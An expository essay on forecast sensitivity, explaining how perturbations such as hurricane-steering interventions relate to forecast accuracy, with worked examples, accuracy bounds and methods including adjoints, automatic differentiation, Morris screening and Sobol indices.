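# Does forecasting a complex system require knowing what would change the forecast?

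## Forecasts, perturbations and what it means for a model to know them

A forecasting model takes a description of a system's current state and predicts its later state. Weather services run such models several times a day, and economists, ecologists and power grid operators have their own. People also ask which disturbances would change the outcome, how large they would have to be, and where they would have to occur. How much of this information a model must contain to predict the outcome well depends on what counts as a disturbance and what it means for a model to "know" something.

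Hurricane Iniki struck the Hawaiian island of Kauai in September 1992 and killed six people. It would have done less wind damage on a track only 100 kilometres further west. In *Using 4D-VAR to Move a Simulated Tropical Cyclone in a Mesoscale Model*, Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner simulated the storm and looked for the smallest change to its starting conditions that would put it 100 kilometres further west six hours later. They used a method that forecasters normally use to fit a model's starting conditions to observations. Ten rounds of adjustment were enough. Scientific American's *Can Hurricanes Be Controlled?* quotes Hoffman as saying that most of the temperature changes were tenths of a degree, and that the largest was nearly 2 °C, in the lowest layer of air west of the storm. Winds mostly changed by two or three miles per hour, but by as much as 20 in a few places.

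The simulation was crude, with grid points 40 kilometres apart, and the experimenters treated the undisturbed run as if it were the real atmosphere, so they found what would have moved the simulated Iniki. They also remarked that accurate forecasting is a "necessary prerequisite" for steering a real storm. That is surely right, but it leaves open whether a good forecasting model also provides the knowledge needed to steer one.

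### The basic terms

The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. On the Iniki grid, temperature and the two horizontal wind components alone account for roughly 230,000 numbers. The *forecast map* is the function that takes the present state to a predicted later state. It may be physics code or a trained neural network, even if no one can write it as a formula. A *perturbation* is a change to the system's state, its rules or an outside force acting on it.

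Nobody cares about all the output numbers equally, so analysts pick a *forecast objective*, a single number computed from the forecast. Errico (1997), in *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, gives the central pressure of a cyclone and the total rainfall over a region as examples. *Sensitivity* is how much the objective changes per unit of a small perturbation. If $J$ is the objective and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are the inputs, the sensitivity to input $k$ is the derivative $\partial J/\partial a_k$, and for small changes the separate effects simply add up:

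$$\Delta J \approx \sum_k \frac{\partial J}{\partial a_k}\,\Delta a_k$$

The *Jacobian* is the table of these derivatives, with a row for every output of the forecast map and a column for every input.

Running the model twice, once from the original start and once from an altered one, measures the impact of one perturbation, not sensitivity in this sense. Errico points out that another perturbation of the same size in the same general location may have a very different effect. Supporting a claim such as "this forecast depends more on the wind here than there" therefore requires either many runs or the derivatives themselves.

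### A system with two numbers

A much smaller system shows most of what matters. Its state is a pair of numbers, and at each step

$$\text{next } x_1 = 0.9\,x_1 + 5\,x_2, \qquad \text{next } x_2 = 0.8\,x_2.$$

Left alone, both variables decay toward zero. $x_2$ loses a fifth of its value per step, and once $x_2$ is negligible, $x_1$ loses a tenth of its value per step. We now start with both at zero and raise $x_2$ by one.

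| Step | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 10.9 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 12.1 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.01 |

The push to $x_2$ fades from the start, but it keeps adding to $x_1$, which decays more slowly. At step six $x_1$ peaks, because in the next step it loses 1.35 and gains only 1.31. Saiprasad, Troude and Sornette (2026), in *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series*, work out the general form of this system, which for these coefficients gives $x_1 = 50\,(0.9^t - 0.8^t)$ after $t$ steps. By their formula, a unit push to $x_2$ produces a response larger than itself as long as the coefficient, here 5, is above about 0.36.

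If the forecast objective is $x_1$ six steps ahead, its sensitivity is 0.53 to today's $x_1$ and about 13.5 to today's $x_2$. These are the top row of the six-step Jacobian. They hold for perturbations of any size because the example is linear, whereas sensitivities in a weather model hold only for small perturbations.

### Chaos, and why most small changes do little

Unlike in this example, small differences between two states of the atmosphere tend to grow. The usual measure is the *Lyapunov exponent* $\lambda$, the average exponential rate at which a tiny difference between two states grows or shrinks. A difference of size $d$ becomes about $d\,e^{\lambda t}$ after time $t$, as long as it stays tiny. A system has as many exponents as its state has numbers, and the largest one sets the long-run growth rate of a typical small difference. If it is positive and the system stays within bounds,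 the system is chaotic. An exponent of 0.35 per day, for instance, would double a small error about every two days.

Both Lyapunov exponents of the two-variable example are negative, about −0.11 and −0.22 per step. The system is not chaotic, but it turns a push of 1 into a response of 13.5. A Lyapunov exponent is a long-run average, so it doesn't show which push will grow or how large it will become before it decays.

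Chaos is sometimes a reason for optimism about steering storms, because the effect of a small intervention might grow large. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* that the same growth limits how far ahead anyone can predict what the intervention will do.

Only some small changes will greatly alter a forecast. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022 and came ashore in Nova Scotia. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model that combines conventional equations with a learned component to find a small change in the initial state of the atmosphere that would turn the storm west into the United States coast within two days, as Hurricane Sandy had turned in 2012. The altered storm arrived with a central pressure of 919 hectopascals, against 976 in the unaltered forecast (lower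 pressure means a stronger storm). They then ran 1,000 forecasts with random temperature changes of similar size, and none produced a storm anywhere near that position or strength.

Part of the reason is the number of directions in which the inputs can be changed. If an objective depends on $N$ inputs, a small random change to them typically has about $1/\sqrt{N}$ times the effect of the worst change of the same overall size. The ratio is about 0.7 for two inputs, which is a small difference, but about one in 480 for the 230,000 numbers of the Iniki grid. Real measurement errors are not spread evenly over all directions, so the exact ratio means little, but it explains how a forecast can change little under a thousand random disturbances and still change a lot under a particular one of the same size.

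*Sensitivity analysis* here means the study of typical or local effects. *Adversarial analysis* looks for the perturbation within a size limit that has the worst effect, called an *adversarial perturbation*. Fluid dynamicists make a similar distinction. *Beyond optimal disturbances* (2023) separates the largest growth that any disturbance can undergo from the mean growth. Someone worried about ordinary measurement error mostly needs the typical figure, while someone attacking or defending a system needs the worst one. Neither figure is a probability, and Hakim and Agrawal state that their storm is possible but of unknown likelihood.

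### Three kinds of perturbation

Some perturbations lead to a *familiar state*, a different starting state that is similar to ones in the data. For example, the air might be half a degree warmer on an otherwise ordinary September day. Others lead to an *unfamiliar state*, which is unlike any in the data. A third kind, *changed rules*, leaves the starting state alone but alters how the system evolves from it or the outside forces that act on the system, as a warmer sea or a new mountain range would.

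Suppose $x_2$ stayed between −1 and 1 in every record of the two-variable example. Then setting $x_2$ to 0.5 gives a familiar state, and setting it to 100 gives an unfamiliar one. Replacing the coefficient 5 with 4 instead changes the rules.

The border between familiar and unfamiliar conditions is blurry in practice. The starting changes in the Fiona search were small, but in the altered forecast the trough of cold air that pulled the storm west reached −22 °C at a height of several kilometres. That is slightly colder than the lowest reading for that date and hour at Wallops Island, Virginia, which is −21 °C in records from 1963 to 2025.

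A simulation by Sawada and colleagues shows what changed rules might look like for a storm. A controller could remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air near a cyclone once an hour for three days. The goal was to raise the central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. The more selective versions removed vapour mainly at spots about 250 kilometres from the centre. All but the most sparing version weakened the storm. Each removal is a small change of state, but a series of them that the atmosphere would never produce by itself amounts to a new outside force. This force is large, equal to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by roughly 25 to 50 per cent, and Sawada and colleagues do not claim that anyone could apply it today.

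All of these are changes to the system, which are different from changes to the data that go into a forecast. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) describes an attack that alters the measurements fed to an AI weather model, by amounts that would pass for ordinary noise, until the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina misses New Orleans. The hurricane's actual path doesn't change, so it still hits the city. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, built similar attacks with smooth changes confined to a few variables and places.

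*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses almost the same calculation for the opposite purpose, perturbing the inputs of AI weather models to study how one might reduce extreme rainfall. An attacker changes the data given to the model, and so needs the model's own sensitivities, whether or not they match the atmosphere's. Changing the weather means changing the air itself, which requires knowing the sensitivities of the atmosphere. A model with badly wrong sensitivities is therefore still open to attack, but it is useless for working out how to steer a storm.

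### Three senses of "knowing"

In the weakest sense, a model knows the effect of a perturbation if its forecast map *fixes* an answer. The map gives a forecast for both the original and the altered state, and the difference between the two forecasts is the answer. Training or programming determines that difference, whether or not anyone computes it. In this sense, every forecasting model knows the effect of every change to its inputs without further training or programming.

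A model cannot directly test the effect of a change for which it has no input. The Glossary of Meteorology's *Adjoint sensitivity* includes boundary conditions and model parameters among the things a forecast can be sensitive to, and a physics-based model usually has a setting for sea temperature. FuXi, an AI weather model, predicts ten variables, but sea surface temperature is not one of them. Because FuXi has no input for a warmer sea, a researcher must first work out what air a warmer sea might have produced, then enter that instead.

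An answer is *extractable* if someone can get it out of the model with manageable effort. A single altered run takes little effort. Finding out which of 230,000 inputs matters most by altering them one at a time takes 230,000 runs, although some methods compute all the sensitivities of one objective in a single backward pass. Hakim and Agrawal needed 1,000 rounds of search on one graphics processor. The effort also depends on access, because someone who has the model's code and parameters can use shortcuts that someone who only receives its forecasts cannot.

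The answer may still not be *true* of the real system, and this sense is the hardest to establish. Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, used FuXi to compute worst-case starting perturbations for twelve Pacific cyclones, then put those perturbations into a conventional physics-based model. The perturbations grew in that model too, and faster than random ones. This is better evidence than FuXi's own output, but it still comes from a model. Pu and colleagues also left the surface variables unperturbed, reasoning that current AI weather models incompletely represent the influence of the sea and other neighbouring systems.

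Evidence from real weather can also be hard to interpret. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) cites work by Vonich and Hakim, who used sensitivities from GraphCast, another AI weather model, to correct the starting conditions and cut ten-day forecast errors by 86 per cent. The corrections may have repaired mistakes in the starting data, but they may also have partly cancelled mistakes in GraphCast. The smaller forecast error alone does not distinguish between these effects.

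Trying out changes on the real system is not a reliable way to learn their effects either. Aircraft seeded Hurricane Esther with silver iodide in 1961, and observers measured a drop in wind energy near the eyewall. But according to Sawada and colleagues, the two decades of Project Stormfury that followed never confirmed a robust effect.

Even "true of the real system" can mean two things. A *descriptive model* reproduces what people observe when nobody intervenes. An *interventional model* also predicts correctly after an *intervention*, a change imposed on the system from outside. For example, plywood sales in a coastal town would help predict where a hurricane comes ashore, because people who have heard the warnings board up their windows. A model that used those sales could be accurate, and its sensitivity to them would correctly describe how days with high sales differ from days with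 low ones. Banning plywood would not move the storm, but it could make the model's forecast wrong. Whether records of the undisturbed system are enough to build an interventional model is a question for causal theory. Forecasting skill cannot settle that question, because a descriptive model like this one loses no accuracy until someone intervenes.

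## What forecast accuracy guarantees about perturbations

Forecasting skill does settle part of the question, and a line of algebra shows which part. Let $J(s)$ be the value that the forecast objective really takes when the system starts from state $s$, and $\hat J(s)$ the model's forecast of it. A perturbation $p$ moves the start to $s+p$. If the model errs by at most $e$ at both starts, then

$$\big|\,[\hat J(s+p)-\hat J(s)]-[J(s+p)-J(s)]\,\big| \;\le\; |\hat J(s+p)-J(s+p)|+|\hat J(s)-J(s)| \;\le\; 2e.$$

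The first bracket is the model's predicted effect of the perturbation and the second is the true effect, so the prediction is off by at most $2e$.

In the two-variable example, let the objective be $x_1$ six steps ahead, and suppose a model's forecast of it is never off by more than 0.5. Raising $x_2$ by 1 increases the objective by 13.5, so the model's predicted change must lie between 12.5 and 14.5. Raising $x_2$ by 0.05 increases the objective by 0.67, so the predicted change could be anywhere from −0.33 to 1.67 and could have the wrong sign.

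A forecaster that is accurate to within $e$ throughout a region must therefore capture, at least roughly, every effect larger than $2e$ in that region, including the worst ones. Suppose a search of the model finds $q$, the perturbation within a size limit that most raises the forecast objective, and let $w$ be the real system's worst perturbation within the same limit. The model's forecast for $q$ is at least as high as its forecast for $w$, and both forecasts are within $e$ of the truth, so the real outcome of $q$ is at most $2e$ below that of $w$. No training method can remove this information from a model that stays accurate across the whole region.

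A model can forecast poorly and still predict the effects of perturbations correctly. If its temperature forecasts are always three degrees too warm, with or without a perturbation, the errors cancel when one forecast is subtracted from the other, so the model gets every effect on temperature exactly right.

The algebra also assumes that a state leads to the same future however it came about, which is true only if the state includes everything that affects that future. This is false in the plywood example, because low sales can result from either a calm week or a ban. When the state omits something relevant, two models with identical forecasts can predict different effects from the same intervention.

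### Small effects and slopes

If the objective is $x$ and a model forecasts $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, the forecast is never off by more than 0.01. But its slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which varies between −9 and 11, while the true slope is 1. The forecast's slope even has the wrong sign at about 47 per cent of starting points. The model still estimates the effect of a 0.5 increase in $x$ as between 0.48 and 0.52, because the ripples, each about 0.006 wide, shift the forecasts before and after the increase by at most 0.01 each.

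Smoothness would rule this out, because a slope error that persists over some distance builds up into a visible forecast error. A model can therefore combine a large slope error with good forecasts only if the slope error keeps reversing. By an inequality due to Edmund Landau, if the forecast error for a single input is at most $e$ along the whole line and its second derivative is at most $K$, the slope error is at most $\sqrt{2eK}$. For the ripple, $K$ is 10,000 and the bound is 14. With $K = 1$ it would be 0.14. But $K$ depends on the curvature of the real system's response as well as the model's, and the real system's curvature can't be determined from forecast scores.

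This problem occurs in trained networks. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) used the Lorenz '63 system, a simplified three-variable model of convection that is a standard test case for chaos. They trained a network on 10,000 points, and its average error on 8,000 others was under 5 per cent. It got the positive Lyapunov exponent about right, at roughly 0.9, but not the strongly negative one, whose true value is about −14.5. The network therefore had roughly the right growth rate for small errors, but the wrong rate for how fast the system settles back after a push off its usual path. When Park and colleagues also trained on the Jacobian, the combined error in the exponents fell from between 10 and 22 to about 0.05 or less across three network designs, even though the networks trained on values alone had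 predicted those values about as accurately.

*Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that four convection models all forecast well but have markedly different sensitivities. AI weather models also get large effects right and small ones wrong. According to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), their forecasts spread apart much as those of physics-based models do after large starting perturbations, but not after tiny ones.

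### Accuracy on average

So far $e$ has been the largest error in a region. Nobody reports this maximum for a weather model. Published scores are averages over many forecasts, so a model can score well and still make a few very bad forecasts.

A forecast with a low average error can still have large errors in some test states, but Markov's inequality limits the share of states where this can happen. If a share $q$ of test states have an error of at least $a$, they contribute at least $q \times a$ to the average error $m$, so $q \le m/a$. If the average error is 0.5 °C, at most 5 per cent of states can have an error of 10 °C or more. If 0.5 °C is instead the root-mean-square error, the same argument applied to squared errors gives at most 0.25 per cent.

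This is good enough for ordinary purposes. If the original and perturbed states are both typical of the test data, the average error in the predicted effect is at most $2m$, by the same algebra as before.

Weather forecasters call especially bad forecasts busts. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a bust as a six-day forecast whose pattern of highs and lows several kilometres up has a correlation below 40 per cent with what happened. Both patterns are measured as departures from normal, so a forecast gets no credit for predicting the usual seasonal pattern. In roughly 640 daily forecasts from June 2024 to February 2026, the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had six busts over Europe, 14 over North America and 12 over East Asia. A hybrid version, which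 pulls the model's large-scale winds and temperatures toward an AI forecast, cut these to three, nine and five, and the centre's operational AI model had slightly fewer. The hybrid and the AI model did not always fail on the same dates, so one model may forecast well from a state where another fails. Global averages also hide differences between places, so the software library in *SAFE* (2025) breaks down the errors of AI weather models by geographical group.

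The states where a model forecasts badly can be rare and still be close to every other state. A model of one variable, for example, might have large errors only in intervals 0.001 wide, spaced 0.1 apart. Only 1 per cent of states would be bad, but no state would be more than 0.05 from a bad one. A random disturbance would seldom land in one of these intervals, but someone choosing the disturbance could always reach one with a shift of at most 0.05.

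An attacker who wants the forecast to fail looks for the states where forecast and outcome differ most. Someone using the model to find the system's real weak points reaches such states unintentionally, by picking the perturbation with the most extreme forecast. Because every forecast is the true outcome plus an error, that perturbation tends to be one whose error exaggerates its effect, and it may do little to the real system.

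Making a network's error small everywhere can require far more samples than making it small on average. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy one-dimensional curve. Its average error was 0.0028, but its worst error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as large. They then proved that any method that guarantees a small error at every input, for every function that a network of a given size could represent, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of input variables and layers. With 15 input variables and seven layers, one of their examples already requires more samples than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. For a small mean squared error, the required number grows only polynomially with the number of input variables.

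*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) extends such limits to neural operators, which are networks that map whole fields, such as a temperature map, to other fields. Their guaranteed root-mean-square error can shrink no faster than about $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ samples, so halving it takes at least about four times as much data. Their guaranteed worst-case error does not shrink like any power of $N$.

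These theorems concern what can be guaranteed when the developer knows only what kind of network could represent the target. Berner and colleagues point out that if the target is known to be a polynomial, for instance, a manageable number of samples is enough to determine it everywhere. Physics rules out many conceivable atmospheres, so a weather model's worst-case error may be far smaller than the theorems suggest, but its average score isn't evidence of that.

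### States outside the data

A model with a good test score can still make arbitrarily large errors at states missing from the test data. In the earlier two-variable example, $x_2$ stays between −1 and 1 in the records. A model that follows the true rule in that range but treats any larger $x_2$ as 1 fits every record perfectly. If someone sets $x_2$ to 100, the model adds 5 to the next $x_1$, while the real system adds 500. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list unprecedented weather extremes among the known failures of AI weather models.

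A small perturbation can take a system outside the training data. If the two-variable system runs undisturbed for 20 steps, $x_2$ shrinks to about 0.01. A model trained only on later records could ignore $x_2$, forecast that $x_1$ loses a tenth per step, and be wrong by about 1 per cent at first and less after that. It would completely miss the response of 13.5 to a push of 1 to $x_2$, even though that push is small next to an $x_1$ of 5.5.

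Chaotic systems that lose energy to friction have a similar property. The states of Lorenz '63 settle onto a set with zero volume, somewhat like a crumpled sheet of paper in a room, so almost any push takes the system off the set that the records cover. This may partly explain why Park and colleagues' networks got the settling rate wrong. But it can't fully explain their failures, because adding records from outside the set did not give the networks the right long-run statistics.

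### What an accurate forecaster cannot avoid knowing

However, any forecaster that is better than a constant guess must contain some information about sensitivity. Suppose the records of the two-variable example contain two days with the same $x_1$, one with $x_2 = 0.5$ and the other with $x_2 = -0.5$. Six steps later, the values of $x_1$ differ by 13.5. A model that errs by at most 1 on each day must give forecasts at least 11.5 apart, which is impossible if it ignores $x_2$. If its forecast map is smooth, its slope must also reach at least 11.5 somewhere between the two states. In general, when two recorded states lie a distance $d$ apart and their outcomes differ by $D$, a smooth model that errs by at most $e$ on each must have a slope of at least $(D-2e)/d$ somewhere between them.

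However, the model may base this distinction on the wrong variable. If a third variable had always risen and fallen with $x_2$, the model could use that variable to distinguish the two days, as the hurricane model uses plywood. To forecast accurately, the model must represent that the two days differ in a way that matters, but it need not represent which difference affects the outcome.

The argument is also weak for rare causes. Suppose that in one state out of every 1,000, some precursor changes the objective by 10. Ignoring the precursor adds at most 0.01 to a model's average error, which could easily be lost when the score is rounded. The effect on mean squared error is larger, at about 0.1 if the model is otherwise nearly perfect. To score well, a model therefore has to capture the strong and common influences on a system, but not necessarily the weaknesses that are rarely exposed.

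### What probability forecasts add

Many forecasters publish probabilities. A probability forecast is *calibrated* if the events it gives a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. To achieve this for outcomes that depend on small unknown disturbances, the forecast needs the right spread around its best guess. If each input $a_k$ has an independent measurement error of typical size $\sigma$, and nothing else is uncertain, then for small errors

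$$\text{spread} = \sigma\sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial a_k}\right)^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ in the two-variable example, the spread of $x_1$ six steps ahead is $0.1 \times \sqrt{0.53^2 + 13.47^2}$, or about 1.35. Dividing by 0.1 gives 13.5, which is also the effect of the worst perturbation of overall size 1. Someone who knows only the published spread and the measurement error can therefore work out how large an effect the worst small perturbation could have, but not which perturbation it is, because swapping the two sensitivities leaves the spread unchanged. With 230,000 inputs, the spread is still only one number. Real measurement errors are unequal and correlated, so in practice this calculation would give a rough estimate of the effect's size.

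A forecaster can even get the spread right without computing a sensitivity, by adding random numbers of the right size to its best guess. To get the spread right on each individual day, however, it needs to know when the system is easily disturbed. Calibration over all days together requires less knowledge, since a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every morning is also calibrated.

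Park and colleagues built something close to this second case, a generative model that learned to reproduce the overall distribution of Lorenz '63 states well but not the rules of motion. The model included randomness, which the real system lacks, and its negative Lyapunov exponent was about −11.8 instead of −14.5.

In the table, $e$ is the largest forecast error at the original and perturbed states, and we assume the state includes everything that matters.

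| Perturbation | What accuracy guarantees |
|---|---|
| To a familiar state, true effect above $2e$ | The right sign, and the size to within $2e$ |
| To a familiar state, true effect below $2e$ | An answer within $2e$, possibly with the wrong sign; no limit on the slope error unless the error is smooth |
| To a familiar state that someone chose on purpose, model accurate only on average | Nothing for that state |
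| Small random disturbances, forecast calibrated day by day | The total spread, but not which input causes it |
| To an unfamiliar state | Nothing |
| Changed rules | Nothing |

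## Computing how a forecast depends on its inputs

A forecasting model determines how any change to its inputs would alter the forecast, but an analyst still has to compute those effects. The analyst first chooses the forecast objective, the inputs to vary and their units, then picks a method and checks the result.

### Choosing the objective, inputs and units

Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025), in *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, looked for the starting conditions that mattered most to a forecast of Hurricane Ian, which formed in the Caribbean in September 2022. They computed how sensitive the total forecast error in a box around the storm was to the starting fields of their own neural weather model. For forecasts up to eight days ahead, the error depended mainly on winds a few kilometres above the Caribbean. At ten and twelve days, it also depended on winds over the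 Pacific, Asia and Europe. The signs of the sensitivities implied that the forecast would have improved if the starting conditions had placed the jet stream slightly further south.

This objective can be computed only after the event, because measuring the error requires the real outcome. Someone who wants to know in advance what could change a storm would choose a number from the forecast itself, such as the highest wind speed in the box. Combining many outputs into one number can also hide effects. If an input warms one town and cools another equally, their average temperature does not change.

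The size of a sensitivity depends on the units of the input. In the two-variable example, $x_1$ two steps ahead has a sensitivity of 0.81 to today's $x_1$ and 8.5 to today's $x_2$. If we count $x_2$ in hundredths, the second figure drops to 0.085 and $x_1$ looks like the more important input. Perkan and colleagues divide each input by its normal variability at that place and height, so that sensitivity is measured per typical departure from normal. That makes sense for ordinary weather, but for deliberate changes it would be better to scale each input by how hard it is to change.

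### Finite differences

The simplest method only requires running the model. The analyst runs it from the original state, raises input $k$ by a small step $h$, runs it again and divides the change in the objective by $h$:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a_k}\approx\frac{J(a_k+h)-J(a_k)}{h}$$

Estimating the slopes by changing each of $n$ inputs in turn takes $n+1$ runs, and the results are approximate. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, points out that a large step increases the approximation error and a small one increases the rounding error. Take $J = x^2$ at $x = 1$, where the true slope is 2, on a computer that keeps about seven digits. A step of 0.1 gives an estimate of 2.1. A step of 0.00000001 gives zero, because the computer rounds 1.00000001 to 1. The total error is smallest with a step of around 0.0003.

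### Carrying sensitivities forward and backward

The *tangent-linear model* needs no step size. It is a second program that carries a tiny perturbation forward alongside the forecast and multiplies it at each step by that step's Jacobian. In the two-variable example this Jacobian is always

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 5\\ 0 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

A perturbation of $(0, 1)$ becomes $(5, 0.8)$ after one step and $(8.5, 0.64)$ after two. This pass gives the effect of today's $x_2$ on both variables two steps later. Computing the effect of today's $x_1$ takes another pass, which starts at $(1, 0)$ and ends at $(0.81, 0)$. Computing the effects of ten million inputs this way would still take ten million passes.

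The *adjoint* works backward from the final state. If the objective is $x_1$ after two steps, its sensitivity to the final state is $(1, 0)$. One step earlier, $x_1$ influences the objective with a coefficient of 0.9 and $x_2$ with a coefficient of 5, so the sensitivities are $(0.9, 5)$. Another step back, $x_1$ influences the objective only through the next $x_1$, which gives $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. But $x_2$ influences it both through the next $x_1$, which contributes $5 \times 0.9 = 4.5$, and through the next $x_2$, which contributes $0.8 \times 5 = 4$. A single backward pass therefore gives the full gradient, $(0.81, 8.5)$.

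In a large model, the number of such routes can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The adjoint avoids listing them by adding up the routes that meet at each variable before going further back.

Weather centres traditionally wrote adjoints by hand, which took a lot of work. *Reverse-mode automatic differentiation* applies the same procedure to any program made of differentiable operations. Suppose a program computes $u = ab$ and then $J = u^2$, with $a = 3$ and $b = 2$:

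1. Run the program forward and keep the intermediate values, here $u = 6$ and $J = 36$.
2. Set the sensitivity of $J$ to itself to 1.
3. Go back through the squaring. The sensitivity to $u$ is $2u = 12$.
4. Go back through the multiplication. The sensitivity to $a$ is $12b = 24$, and the sensitivity to $b$ is $12a = 36$.

*Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) lists several people who came up with reverse-mode differentiation independently. One was the computer scientist Seppo Linnainmaa, who thought of it in 1970 and used it to estimate rounding errors. Developers of neural networks call it backpropagation and use it for training, so the software that trains an AI weather model can also compute how sensitive the model's forecasts are to their inputs.

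Automatic differentiation can even supply an adjoint for part of a conventional model. Xiao, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of tangent linear and adjoint models for neural networks*, did this for the China Meteorological Administration's global model, in which a neural network had replaced the code for one physical process. Their tool differentiates a chosen weighted sum of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. The user doesn't need to know how the network works inside.

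### What a gradient costs

Each operation in the forward run requires only a small calculation in the backward pass. For example, the multiplication $u = ab$ requires two more multiplications, one for each factor, no matter how many inputs the program has.

Baur and Strassen (1983), in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*, proved a general version of this for functions built from additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. Computing such a function together with all its derivatives takes at most three times as many multiplications and divisions as computing the function alone, and at most four times as many operations in total. Griewank (1989), in *On Automatic Differentiation*, gives a limit for reverse mode of five times the computation needed for the function alone. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts the usual multiple in practice at about four to five,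 though the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe put it at 1.5 in 1982.

Suppose a forecast with ten million inputs takes one minute to run. Computing its sensitivity to every input would take 19 years with finite differences, but five minutes with a gradient at Griewank's limit. This is why it is so hard to keep a model's sensitivities secret after publishing its code and parameters.

The saving applies to one objective at a time, so a thousand objectives can take a thousand times as much computation. Griewank shows that no method can compute the whole Jacobian with little computation in general, because it may contain far more separate numbers than the forecast takes operations to compute. With ten million inputs and as many outputs, it would fill 400 terabytes at four bytes per number. In practice, analysts compute the Jacobian's effect on particular perturbations or objectives, which is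 also enough for worst-case searches.

Reverse mode also needs a lot of memory, because the backward pass uses the intermediate values of the forward run in reverse order. A state of ten million numbers takes 40 megabytes, so a forecast of 1,000 steps would need 40 gigabytes for the states alone, and more for the values inside each step. *Checkpointing* reduces this by storing only some states and recomputing the rest. If the program keeps every 32nd state and reruns one stretch of 32 steps at a time, it holds about 64 states at once, or 2.6 gigabytes, but has to do roughly one extra forward run.

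### Sampling the whole range

A gradient describes the model near one starting state, so it may be a poor guide to which inputs matter when they could lie anywhere in a wide range. For $J = ab$, both sensitivities are zero at $a = b = 0$, even though the two inputs together determine $J$. *Global* methods run the model at many points across the range. They don't need the model's code, so they also work on a forecasting service that returns only results.

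*Morris screening* needs fewer model runs than the other common method. The analyst picks a random point in the input range and changes the inputs one at a time by a fixed step, leaving each at its new value. The resulting change in the objective, divided by the step, is that input's "elementary effect". A path through all $k$ inputs takes $k+1$ runs, and ten or twenty paths are often enough. An input is important if its average effect, ignoring signs, is large. If its effect also varies a lot from path to path, the response is curved or depends on the other inputs.

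*Sobol indices*, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of the objective among independent inputs. Each input has two indices:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[J\mid a_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(J)},\qquad T_i=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[J\mid a_{\sim i}]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(J)}$$

Here $E[J \mid a_i]$ is the average of the objective when input $i$ is known, and $a_{\sim i}$ is all the inputs except $i$. $S_i$ is the share of the variance due to input $i$ alone, and $T_i$ also includes the share due to its interactions with other inputs. For $J = ab$, where both inputs vary independently with mean zero, each $S_i$ is 0 and each $T_i$ is 1, so knowing only one input does not change the average of $J$.

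To estimate these indices, an analyst draws two random sets of $N$ input combinations and runs the model on both. For each input, the analyst then replaces that input's values in the first set with those from the second and runs the model again. With $k$ inputs, this takes $N(k+2)$ runs in total.

In the two-variable example, suppose $x_1$ typically varies by 10 and $x_2$ by only 0.1. The value of $x_1$ six steps ahead is about 25 times more sensitive to today's $x_2$ than to today's $x_1$, but today's $x_1$ accounts for 94 per cent of the variance because it varies so much more. The share of variance is useful for deciding what to measure more accurately, and the gradient for deciding where a small push would have the most effect.

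| Method | Cost with 10 inputs | Cost with 10 million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | 11 runs | 10 million runs |
| Adjoint or reverse mode | As much as 5 runs or less | The same |
| Morris screening, 10 paths | 110 runs | 100 million runs |
| Sobol indices, $N = 1{,}000$ | 12,000 runs | 10 billion runs |

Global methods work best with at most a few dozen uncertain settings, such as the parameters of a climate or economic model. They are less suited to finding weak points, because random sampling can miss a narrow range of inputs in which the forecast changes sharply. Sampling inputs independently also produces combinations that never occur in the real system, such as summer sea temperatures with winter air temperatures.

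### Sensitivity and attribution

Many tools for explaining neural networks compute *attributions*, which divide a forecast among its inputs. People easily confuse these with sensitivities. Suppose that in the two-variable example $x_1$ is 20 today and $x_2$ is 0. The two-step forecast of $x_1$ is 16.2, and an attribution relative to a baseline of zero assigns all of it to $x_1$. Yet raising $x_2$ by 1 would raise the forecast by 8.5, while raising $x_1$ by 1 would raise it by only 0.81.

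*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* applies seven explanation methods to a network that forecasts the Lorenz '63 system 0.25 time units ahead with an error of under 1 per cent. It compares the results with equivalent quantities derived from Lorenz's equations. The methods fell into three groups: plain gradients, methods that roughly multiply each gradient by its input, and methods that compare the input with a chosen baseline. Each group agreed best with its own counterpart from the equations. The correlation between plain gradients and gradients multiplied by inputs was close to zero when signs were included.

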